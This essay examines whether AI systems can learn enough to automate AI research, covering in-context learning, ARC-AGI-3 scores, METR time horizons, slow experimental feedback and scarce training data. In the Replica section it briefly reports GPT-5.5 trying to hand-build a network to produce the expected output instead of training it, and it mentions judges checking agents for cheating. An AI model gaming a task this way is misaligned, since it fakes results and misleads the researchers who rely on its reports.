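The main results date from 2024. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) recounts that the first systems scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, on a 100-point scale that measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Those systems could not fit the whole grammar book into their input. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens, was given all of it and scored 59.1, above the human score. Both the model and the amount of context changed, so the improvement doesn't show how much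 the extra pages helped.

Later work raised doubts about what the models had learned from the book. Aycock and colleagues found in 2025 that models made little use of the grammatical explanations and relied on the example sentences. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) similarly found that adding grammar excerpts to the prompt barely helped models translate Manchu, an endangered language of China. The models seemed to be matching words and patterns, whereas a linguist could use a stated rule to build a sentence unlike any of the examples.

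Training can improve this. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave a model with 4 billion weights dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for several little-documented languages. They trained one copy to imitate correct translations and another by reinforcement learning, with the translation score as the reward. Then they tested both on five unrelated languages, again with reference material in the prompt:

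| Version of the model | Languages seen in training | Unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34 | 18 |
| Trained by imitation | 60 | 9 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 52 | 27 |

The imitation-trained copy got better at the languages it practised and worse at using a dictionary for a new one. The other copy seems to have learned something about using reference material, though a score of 27 still indicates a poor translation.

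Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes a broader test of 1,899 tasks based on material that models should not have seen in pretraining, such as fictional legal systems and invented game rules. The first ten leading models tested solved only 17.2% of the tasks on average. But a task counts as solved only if the answer passes all of its checks, of which there are about 17 per task. A model that passed each check 90% of the time, independently, would also solve about 17% of the tasks. Real failures probably cluster, so the true pass rate per check may be lower than 90%, but the 17.2% figure still makes the models look worse at learning from context than they were.

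### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of how efficiently AI systems learn. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on cells, but nobody explains what the controls do, what the rules are or how to win. Later levels combine what the player discovered in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and any resemblance to existing games, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

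The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25% on that level. Later levels count for more, and a level the AI never finishes scores zero. Thinking does not lower the score, so the test measures how much experience of a game a player needs.

When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The table gives later scores under two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The scores come from ARC Prize's results page, except the standard-setup figures for the last three models, which come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

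| Model | Released | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once leading models work out a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

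The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level. It leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it is not easy to match. ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that members of the public, who got one attempt at each game, finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games.

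People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. In AI research, the number of actions a model takes may matter more than the cost of its reasoning, because the equivalent of an action is often an experiment that occupies expensive chips.

### New rules or familiar parts?

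These games still use ideas that a model has seen before, such as objects, symmetry and gravity. A game might combine familiar parts in a new way, such as a rotating arm and a barrier that opens when two colours match.

Results from July show how much a model could improve just by recombining skills it already had. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built software that made existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Without any change to its weights, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.33% to 95.35% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. The model could already write programs and test hypotheses, but people had supplied the idea of using those skills in this order.

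Such help doesn't always transfer. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a different set of tools, built with knowledge of three public games. These tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's September result is stronger evidence of learning because nobody gave the model a strategy for these games. The model invented its own shorthand for objects and controls, then used it to plan several moves ahead.

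OpenAI could still have trained Astra on thousands of similar games. The test's designers warned about this in the spring, after finding signs that leading models had been trained on earlier ARC puzzles. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the code numbers that ARC's data files assign to colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the numbers nor the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games different from the public ones. That rules out memorising the answers, but it doesn't rule out extensive practice at small grid games.

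In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive but thought the key unknown was how robust its model-building would be in open-ended tasks. ARC Prize notes that its games are closed-ended and deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. This is rarely true of an experiment.

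Commercial video games are longer and messier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from 27 November, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. Erdil does not expect full automation soon; his median date for it is 2040. If his prediction about games comes true, the systems may still have learned some of the games in training, because popular games have detailed walkthroughs online and a company can also train a model on the game itself. A game released after the model finished training would be a much better test of learning.

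Even an unseen game can't fully show whether a model has learned a new skill or combined old ones in a new way, because nobody can list everything a leading model has practised. Some tests get closer by giving a model the same task with and without the new material. If its score hardly changes, it was relying on what it already knew. *CLBench-V*, a test with images as well as text, distinguishes between finding information in the input, applying it, and learning new knowledge. The best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 overall.

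*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests systems on sequences of tasks from six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and signal processing. These fields are closer to research than coloured grids are. Tasks within a field share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent. The benchmark measures learning from experience directly, by comparing a system that remembers earlier tasks, and so can discover the structure, with one that starts afresh each time. The best system gained only 25.4% from remembering earlier tasks, on the benchmark's normalised scale. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may well do better.

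### What gets lost

Every model has a context window, a limit on how much input it can take at once. One long extract from the Kalamang grammar is about 100,000 tokens, and together with the sentences and word list it was too long for Meta's Llama 3 models. A million-token window holds about ten such extracts, but a research project that runs for weeks can produce far more text than that. The system must then drop old material or replace it with a summary, which may omit a detail that matters later.

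On the 167 combinations of ARC-AGI-3 game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both setups, the runs that kept its reasoning used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. In the standard setup, much of Astra's work was probably rediscovering what it had already worked out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning kept and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with only its notes.

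Claude had a similar problem when it played Pokémon in public demonstrations. It got stuck in loops and had to relearn the same things dozens of times.

### Making the learning last

The simplest way to keep what a model has learned after a session ends is to write it down. In one experiment, Astra could run its own code and built small software libraries for individual games. For a maze game it wrote a navigation program, added rules for combat, modelled the moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. A later session could reuse such files. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in the 2026 ARC Prize's paper track with a related approach. They saved a complete history of what the model saw and did, and let the model search it with code.

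Notes can also preserve mistakes. In *Continual Learning Bench*, leaving past work in the context worked better than dedicated memory systems on most tasks. The memory systems often stored overly general rules or outdated beliefs, and more expensive systems didn't reliably do better. A researcher's assistant that records "a higher learning rate helps" after one lucky run might repeat the error through a month of experiments.

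A system can also learn a new task by changing its weights during use. To solve a puzzle with three worked examples, it can make many altered copies of the examples, for instance by rotating them or swapping colours, and train briefly on these before answering. This worked well on the older ARC tests, where the player infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. The winning team in the 2025 contest combined it with synthetic puzzles and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of 4 billion weights. In 2026 the top score was 91.25%, and Faisal credits this kind of adaptation, along with symbolic reasoning, for the year's progress.

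Very small systems can solve some puzzles from a few examples without any pretraining. CompressARC, which won third place among the 2025 papers, trains on one puzzle at a time and uses no other data. ARC Prize reports that it scores 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only about 1,000 puzzles. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither system could have learned the rules from the internet. But Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so even this model mostly recombines concepts it has already seen.

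A third approach, self-distillation, moves what a model learned from its context into a lasting form:

1. One copy of the model answers many questions with the new document in view.
2. Another copy trains to give the same answers without seeing the document.
3. Later sessions use the trained copy and no longer need the document in their input.

*Cartridges* uses a version of this in which the model generates its own practice material from a long text. Training on that material produces a compact memory that a lab can load when needed. *SIEVE* (2026) changes the model's weights instead. For Kalamang, it splits about 50,000 tokens of reference material into units, such as a single grammar rule or a group of word translations, and uses those to train the model.

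Self-distillation can keep only what the first copy learned from the context. If that copy matched example sentences instead of using the grammar rules, the second will too. Changing the weights also risks damaging other abilities, as Huan's team found with imitation training. *Continual Learning Bench* tested no methods that change weights, so it is unclear how they would compare with plain context on that kind of task.

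### A technique invented last week

Suppose a lab's AI systems invent a new training technique, and a week later the record of it consists of ten write-ups of 15,000 tokens each, 200,000 tokens of code and 50 experiment logs of 5,000 tokens each. The total is 600,000 tokens, which would have fit in Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window in 2024. A current model could read all of it before starting work.

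Learning from context would probably be enough for a model to use many new techniques. A new way of adjusting weights, for example, consists of ordinary mathematics and code, and the model has seen vast amounts of both. It needs to learn how these familiar parts fit together, which the best models now do in ARC-AGI-3 with less experience than people need. Forethought's earlier argument that a write-up can't replace a large body of examples applies mainly to learning through training. Forethought also lists more flexible in-context learning over longer tasks as a possible remedy.

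Improving the technique is harder. Logs of 50 small runs may not show when the technique will fail in a large run, so the model would have to choose new experiments and learn from noisy results. *Continual Learning Bench* is a better guide to this ability than ARC-AGI-3, and progress on it was modest as of June.

Relying on context also takes a lot of compute when many agents use the technique. If 10,000 sessions each read the full record, they process 6 billion tokens, though a provider can avoid some of this work by reusing the processed text. Each session also has to work out the same implications again. Once a technique proves useful, a lab would have good reason to train it into the model's weights, and the sessions that used it successfully would supply new training examples.

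## What do long tasks and slow feedback cost?

To improve a new training technique, a lab has to run experiments, and some of them take months. This delay is a different problem from having too few examples, because a lab can often buy more examples but has no way to get the result of a three-month experiment by tomorrow.

Suppose a lab trains a model in ten rounds. In each round the model makes 1,000 attempts at the same time on 1,000 machines, and the lab trains on the results before starting the next round. The lab always ends up with 10,000 attempts, but the time it needs depends on how long each one lasts:

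| Length of one attempt | Time for ten rounds | Total machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 69 days |
| 1 day | 10 days | 27 years |
| 3 months | 30 months | 2,500 years |

With 2,000 machines the lab could double the number of attempts per round, but ten rounds would still take 30 months, because each round starts from the model that the previous round produced. Bigger rounds might reduce the number of rounds needed to eight, which would save six months. The lab could also make all 10,000 attempts in a single three-month round, but they would all come from the untrained model, which may hardly ever succeed.

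The relevant time is how long the task takes the AI. METR notes on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent that is five times faster would finish a person's 40-hour week of work in eight hours, and ten rounds would take just over three days. But a faster agent doesn't shorten the wait when a task depends on a physical process, such as a crop growing. AI research falls between these two cases because some of its experiments take minutes and others take months.

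### How much one attempt can teach

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the chance of passing is p, the average information in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit when p is 1 in 2, 0.47 when it is 1 in 10, and 0.08 when it is 1 in 100. It falls because a lab learns little from results it could have predicted. At even odds, a machine running ten-minute attempts produces six bits an hour, while one running three-month attempts produces one bit every three months, about 13,000 times slower. In pretraining, by contrast, the text supplies a correct answer for every token.

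A single bit also doesn't show which step caused the result, which is known as the credit assignment problem. An agent might take 400 steps over two days and fail because, at step 30, it let test questions into the training data. Standard GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same negative advantage, so training discourages the 399 harmless steps along with the harmful one. Over many attempts this mostly averages out, since the harmless steps also appear in successful attempts. But a lab may not be able to run many two-day attempts.

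Most experiments produce more than a pass or a fail. A training run leaves a record of how the loss changed, and a broken program usually prints an error message. A person or a model can often find the cause of a failure by reading one such record. Training that reduces each attempt to a single score discards most of this information.

### How long a task can models finish?

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

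*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They have since grown faster:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
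| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

These figures come from different versions of METR's tasks, and the later figures are less certain. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because there were few very long tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

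METR then added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, which fits the result for Astra. If that rate continued, horizons would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about the middle of 2028.

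Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

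Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones.

A more serious limitation is that most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can score. Companies can build RL environments most easily for this kind of work, so time horizons mainly measure progress where practice data is easiest to produce. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program does the scoring.

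The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations good enough to use. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

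Results from real workplaces support this. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Their 50% horizon on such work therefore seems to be a few hours, not a week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that METR's trend predicts at 80% reliability with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

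Naam's predictions depend on converting a general capability index into hours, which adds error. Some of the tasks employees assign may also be impossible. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

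### Why longer tasks are harder

One likely reason is that models have had little practice at long tasks, which are harder to build and cost more to run than short ones. Ten thousand agent-hours allow 60,000 ten-minute attempts but only 250 forty-hour ones. If lack of practice is the main problem, models should improve as companies build more long tasks.

Toby Ord has suggested that models might have a small, constant chance of making a fatal mistake at every moment of a task. A model that succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks would then succeed 25% of the time at two-hour tasks and 0.1% of the time at ten-hour tasks. If the model became more reliable at each step, it could complete longer tasks without any practice at them.

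Random slips are probably part of the explanation, but the simple version doesn't fit the data well. Agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on. METR also looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. METR runs each task six times, and the model succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. If every attempt were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times. Something about the task itself, such as a skill the model lacks, must often decide the outcome.

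A model continues from whatever is in its context, so one mistake or piece of poor work may also lead to more. It may lose track of important details as the context fills up. Some models also manage their time badly. In an eight-hour machine-learning experiment, models have often misjudged how long a program will take or persisted with a failing idea, while a good researcher drops an approach that isn't working and saves time for a final run.

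Long tasks also tend to require more judgement. The instructions for a ten-line function can be complete, but a month-long project involves deciding what the user needs and which parts of the code will be hard to maintain. If models lack this judgement, giving them longer tasks with automatic scoring would not teach them much of it.

One reply is that many long tasks are chains of short ones, so a model that is good at the short tasks may need very few examples of the whole chain. METR tries to exclude the obvious cases, and would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Even debugging consists of short steps, such as reading an error, guessing its cause and testing the guess. Good notes can help a model keep track of what it has already tried.

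Long chains of steps still fail easily when nobody checks each step. A model that gets each of 40 steps right 95% of the time will complete all 40 only 13% of the time. If a program catches every failed step and the model can retry it once, the success rate rises to 90%. Splitting up a task therefore helps most when each part has its own test, which is more common in software than in choosing a research question.

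People don't need many examples of long projects either. A researcher may complete only a handful of year-long projects before doing them well. Some practice seems necessary, since students who have only written three-paragraph essays often struggle with their first long paper. But people may need so few examples just because they are more sample-efficient than models in general, and not because of anything special about long tasks. A model that needed to learn from 10,000 year-long projects could never get them in time, while one that learned well from experience during a project might need only a few.

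### Training on slow and loosely defined work

Even when a lab is willing to run slow attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning can push a model towards quick ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) reports this in a model with 3 billion weights, trained on tasks from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. On one task, the model settled on a method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, even though a slower method scored 0.65.

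The reason is that many machines were running attempts at once, and training used each result as soon as it arrived. In 100 minutes, a machine running one-minute programs contributes 100 updates, while one running ten-minute programs contributes 10. Yang and colleagues corrected this imbalance by weighting each update by the program's running time, so that 10 updates from ten-minute programs count as much as 100 from one-minute programs.

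They also gave partial credit. A separate copy of the original model, which training did not change, added print statements to each program to report milestones such as loading the data. A program that failed scored −10 plus 0.1 for each milestone it reached, while a program that worked received its contest score. The model being trained could then learn from the difference between failing at the start and failing at the last step.

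With both changes, the small model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, on 8 of 12 tasks, and by 22% on average across all 12. The small model had trained on these tasks, while the larger one used only prompts and a search program. The result shows that training on slow tasks can work. But weighting the updates only keeps training from neglecting slow methods. It doesn't make slow programs run any faster.

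Other work is both slow and hard to score. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks based on 100 papers about machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one figure removed and has an hour to reproduce the experiment behind that figure, using a seventh of one high-end chip. Many of the original experiments were far bigger, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

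No program can check whether an agent has done this well. Falck and colleagues had one model write a marking guide, or rubric, for each task without seeing the missing figure. A second model then inspected the agent's code and results, with that figure for comparison, and scored the attempt on five points, including whether the experiment tested the paper's claim and whether the agent had cheated. They averaged three such scores during training to reduce noise. The second model also estimated how much each of the agent's turns had contributed to the result, which gives training more guidance than spreading one score evenly over the whole attempt.

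They used this to train Faraday, an agent with 27 billion weights that directs GPT-5.5 as its programmer. On 60% of 68 tasks from fields it had not trained on, Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. In one replication, a small network failed to learn a rhythm, and GPT-5.5 tried to build the network by hand to produce the right output. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network properly.

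The scores depend on how good the judge is. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts in difficult cases, chosen because two automatic judges disagreed about them. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.19, while the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.30. In a further test on 41 comparisons where the judge strongly preferred Faraday, people preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29.

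Attempts were limited to one hour partly to fit in enough practice. Faraday's training included at least 461 updates, which would take about 19 days if each had to wait for hour-long attempts to finish, and almost nine years if the attempts took a week. Practice on short tasks may still help with longer ones. Faraday beat Claude on five of eight bigger replications, each expected to need less than eight hours on eight chips. That is encouraging, but eight tasks are too few to establish whether the practice carries over.

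All the agents did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suspect this is partly because less has been written about those papers and partly because newer experiments are harder to scale down. Replication is easier to judge than original research, because somebody has already published the result.

On tasks that take days, labs can have people rescue attempts that would otherwise fail. *Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes APOLLO, a system in which an agent can work on a research task for 30 hours or more. A person checks on the agent from time to time and gives advice when it is heading in the wrong direction. Training then uses only the agent's good steps, so a single imperfect attempt can provide many useful examples.

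The open model GLM-4.5 improved by more than 50% on InnovatorBench, a set of AI research tasks, after training with APOLLO, which uses occasional human advice. It scored 28% higher than a version trained without the advice. These figures suggest that training without advice would have raised the score by about 17%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the advice of people who knew how to do the work. Giving such advice takes far less time than demonstrating every step, but it still depends on experts.

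### When experiments set the pace

Outside software, the slowest step is often physical. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Progress is slow partly because the most important failures are rare. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. Cars that averaged exactly one death per 100 million miles would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving 300 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles with no deaths to be 95% confident that its cars' death rate was below one per 100 million miles.

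More machines do help here. If each car drives 150 miles a day, a fleet of 3,000 covers the distance in about 22 months, and a fleet of 30,000 covers it in a little over two months. But a major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles, so a company that makes ten such changes in turn may need ten rounds of testing. In practice, companies also count minor crashes, which are more common, and test rare situations in simulation. Progress can still be steady when feedback is slow. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended METR's time-horizon measurements to areas including self-driving and found similar exponential trends across domains, though the horizons were very different and the data for many domains was less reliable.

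Some laboratory experiments gain much more from parallel work than others. A robot can test thousands of chemical mixtures overnight if each reaction takes minutes. But laboratory mice live for two to three years, so finding out whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long, however many mice the laboratory has. Similarly, if a battery must survive 3,000 charging cycles of four hours each, a full test takes 500 days. Charging the battery faster shortens the test but heats the battery, which may change how it wears out.

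A model's prediction can sometimes replace an experiment. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes or hours, while measuring one in a laboratory can take months. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 shapes that researchers had measured in laboratories over about five decades and published in a common format.

Scientists can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about, but this can mislead them. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. In 1989 a trial that counted deaths found that patients taking one of two such drugs died more often than those taking a placebo. An AI system trained on heartbeat readings alone would have learned to recommend the drugs.

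Clinical trials can be quick when the outcome is common and appears early. Pfizer and BioNTech's main COVID-19 vaccine trial enrolled more than 43,000 people and collected the 170 cases it needed for its final analysis in under four months. It would have taken longer with fewer volunteers, but no number of them could have shown in four months whether protection lasted two years.

Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test in people. If AI made discovery instant, the total would only fall from ten years to seven. AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test. If the share of candidates that succeed in trials rose from one in ten to one in five, companies would need half as many trials for each approved drug, though each trial would take just as long.

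Faster discovery could also leave laboratories with even more ideas than they can test. If AI helps a laboratory come up with 50 promising experiments a year instead of ten, but it can still run only five, its backlog of untested ideas grows by 45 a year instead of five. The longer list is still useful, since the best five of 50 ideas are probably better than the best five of ten, but only if a person or an AI system can tell which five are worth testing.

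## Which parts of AI research lack examples?

The jobs that make up AI research differ greatly in how much a model could learn from practising them. A programmer who fixes a bug usually knows within minutes whether the fix worked, and millions of similar fixes are public. A research director who commits most of a company's chips to one training run waits months for the result, and may make only a few such decisions in a career.

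The table gives rough ratings for seven activities. They are judgements, because AI companies don't publish most of their internal records.

| Activity | Existing examples | Time to a result | How reliable is the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Hundreds of millions of public code changes | Seconds to minutes | High for whether it works, lower for quality |
| Preparing data | Many public collections and filters | Hours to days, using small models | Good for whichever test the lab picks |
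| Running and watching experiments | Few in public, many inside labs | Minutes to days | High for crashes, lower for subtle faults |
| Reading results | Many papers, few records of misreadings | Days to weeks, after a follow-up experiment | Moderate |
| Choosing questions | Published choices, but few rejected ones | Months to years | Low |
| Planning large training runs | Perhaps a dozen per company | Three to four months | Exact for the plan chosen, unknown for the others |
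| Inventing new methods | Few successes, mostly unrecorded failures | Days for a small trial, months at full size | Good at small scale, uncertain at large scale |

Code is the easiest case because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching models to code would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. But code that passes tests isn't always good. Reed notes that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real programs. Such flaws may matter less in research, where a program is often used for only one experiment.

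Several other jobs could have plenty of examples if labs made them. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that there are clear ways to produce many scored examples of jobs such as running experiments, fixing small faults along the way, looking for suspicious logic in code and alerting people when something goes wrong. For instance, a lab could take a healthy training run, set the learning rate ten times too high, and score a model on whether it finds the fault. However, real faults may be stranger than the ones people think of planting.

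Interpreting a result is harder to score. OpenAI's loss figures are public, but specialists still disagree about whether a backlog of ordinary improvements caused the sudden fall.

Large training runs are rare. OpenAI's published series, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, and some of those may share a pretraining run. gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. Nobody repeats such a run to see how a different plan would have turned out. But one run can supply many examples of smaller jobs, such as recovering from a fault. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. Automation handled almost all of them, and only three needed significant manual intervention.

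New methods also come with almost no written material to learn from, a problem that Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Finding a technique is easier than understanding it deeply. Forethought compares this to general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

### Is AI research like solving maths problems?

Patel ended a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast by asking whether AI systems that learn much less efficiently than people could still solve the remaining research problems. By November, after three months of debating the question and watching AI solve famous problems in mathematics, Patel thought they could, and that AI as good as the best human AI researchers might be only a couple of months away. Patel had changed position on what AI research requires, not on how efficiently models learn.

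Ord objected that AI can prove theorems without being able to ask good questions. Patel accepts that there is little evidence it can ask them, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. Being unable to ask good questions is a serious gap in mathematics, because mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, and settling an obscure conjecture is useful mostly when it leads to new ideas. AI companies, by contrast, want to know which training recipe produces a better model, and they don't need a theory of why it works. Patel therefore thinks the equivalent of working through random conjectures would be enormously valuable in AI research.

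Patel also thinks that a persistent system that can connect ideas from neighbouring fields could easily find many improvements. For example, Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented the transformer two years before it was published in 2017. Researchers already knew that attention, which lets a model draw on distant parts of its input, could carry information across long texts and allow more of the training to run in parallel.

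Gundlach's experiments with old and new designs give this some support. The transformer clearly beat the older LSTM even in the smallest runs, so a tiny trial could have revealed its advantage. But Douglas is describing an idea that worked, and nobody has counted the equally plausible combinations that would have failed. Current models don't yet do this kind of research alone. Owen (2026) asks *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and gives an early "no".

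### Who decides what to measure?

Cindy Wu objected on X that a system can only improve a score after someone has defined it. Researchers have to turn a vague aim, such as intelligence, into something a program can score, and a model must not be able to raise the score by cheating. Wu considers this most of the work of building general AI, and thinks Patel avoided it by saying that AI will automate data. The risk of cheating is often called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

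Patel replied that good measures already exist. In pretraining, the goal itself is to lower held-out loss, which a program can calculate exactly. For broader ability, Patel suggested counting how many open maths problems a model solves, or timing how fast it masters a video game it has never seen. Another suggestion is to time how quickly a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

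Patel adds that real advances improve results on many measures at once. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at predicting other text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school maths and simple coding problems, and the same approach became useful in many other fields.

Pretraining loss measures progress exactly, but only in pretraining. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows. A lab that judged every idea by pretraining loss would have seen no benefit in the training behind reasoning models such as o1.

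Loss also can't show which training data is better. The September experiment that mixed old and new recipes with old and new text was by Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), they had to rank the texts by test scores instead, and other tests could have produced a different ranking. A lab has to decide which skills matter, the decision Wu was describing, before a program can choose a dataset.

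Patel's argument is strongest when the data stays fixed and only the model's design or training method changes. Loss is then a fair way to compare the results, and AI systems could try thousands of variations without anyone having to define intelligence.

Broader tests tend to become less informative over time. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI companies treat the popular tests as training goals, so fast-rising scores don't show that models are improving equally fast at everything. ARC-AGI-3 resembles Patel's test of unseen games, and the best models nearly mastered it within about six months, perhaps partly by practicing on similar games. Someone then has to design a new test, and designing a good one is itself a research task with few examples.

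### Can a program tell which data is better?

The other half of Wu's objection is about where the data comes from. Patel replied that public pretraining datasets have improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in any other field, so AI systems that can do machine-learning research could do it too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the related point that much of the past improvement in data was of a kind a lab could test automatically.

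This reply covers only part of the data that Patel worried about. Patel's June essay was mainly about demonstrations and marking schemes from lawyers, consultants and other specialists, which filtering web pages can't replace. A shortage of this expert data matters less for AI research than for law, because the experts in AI research already work at the AI companies.

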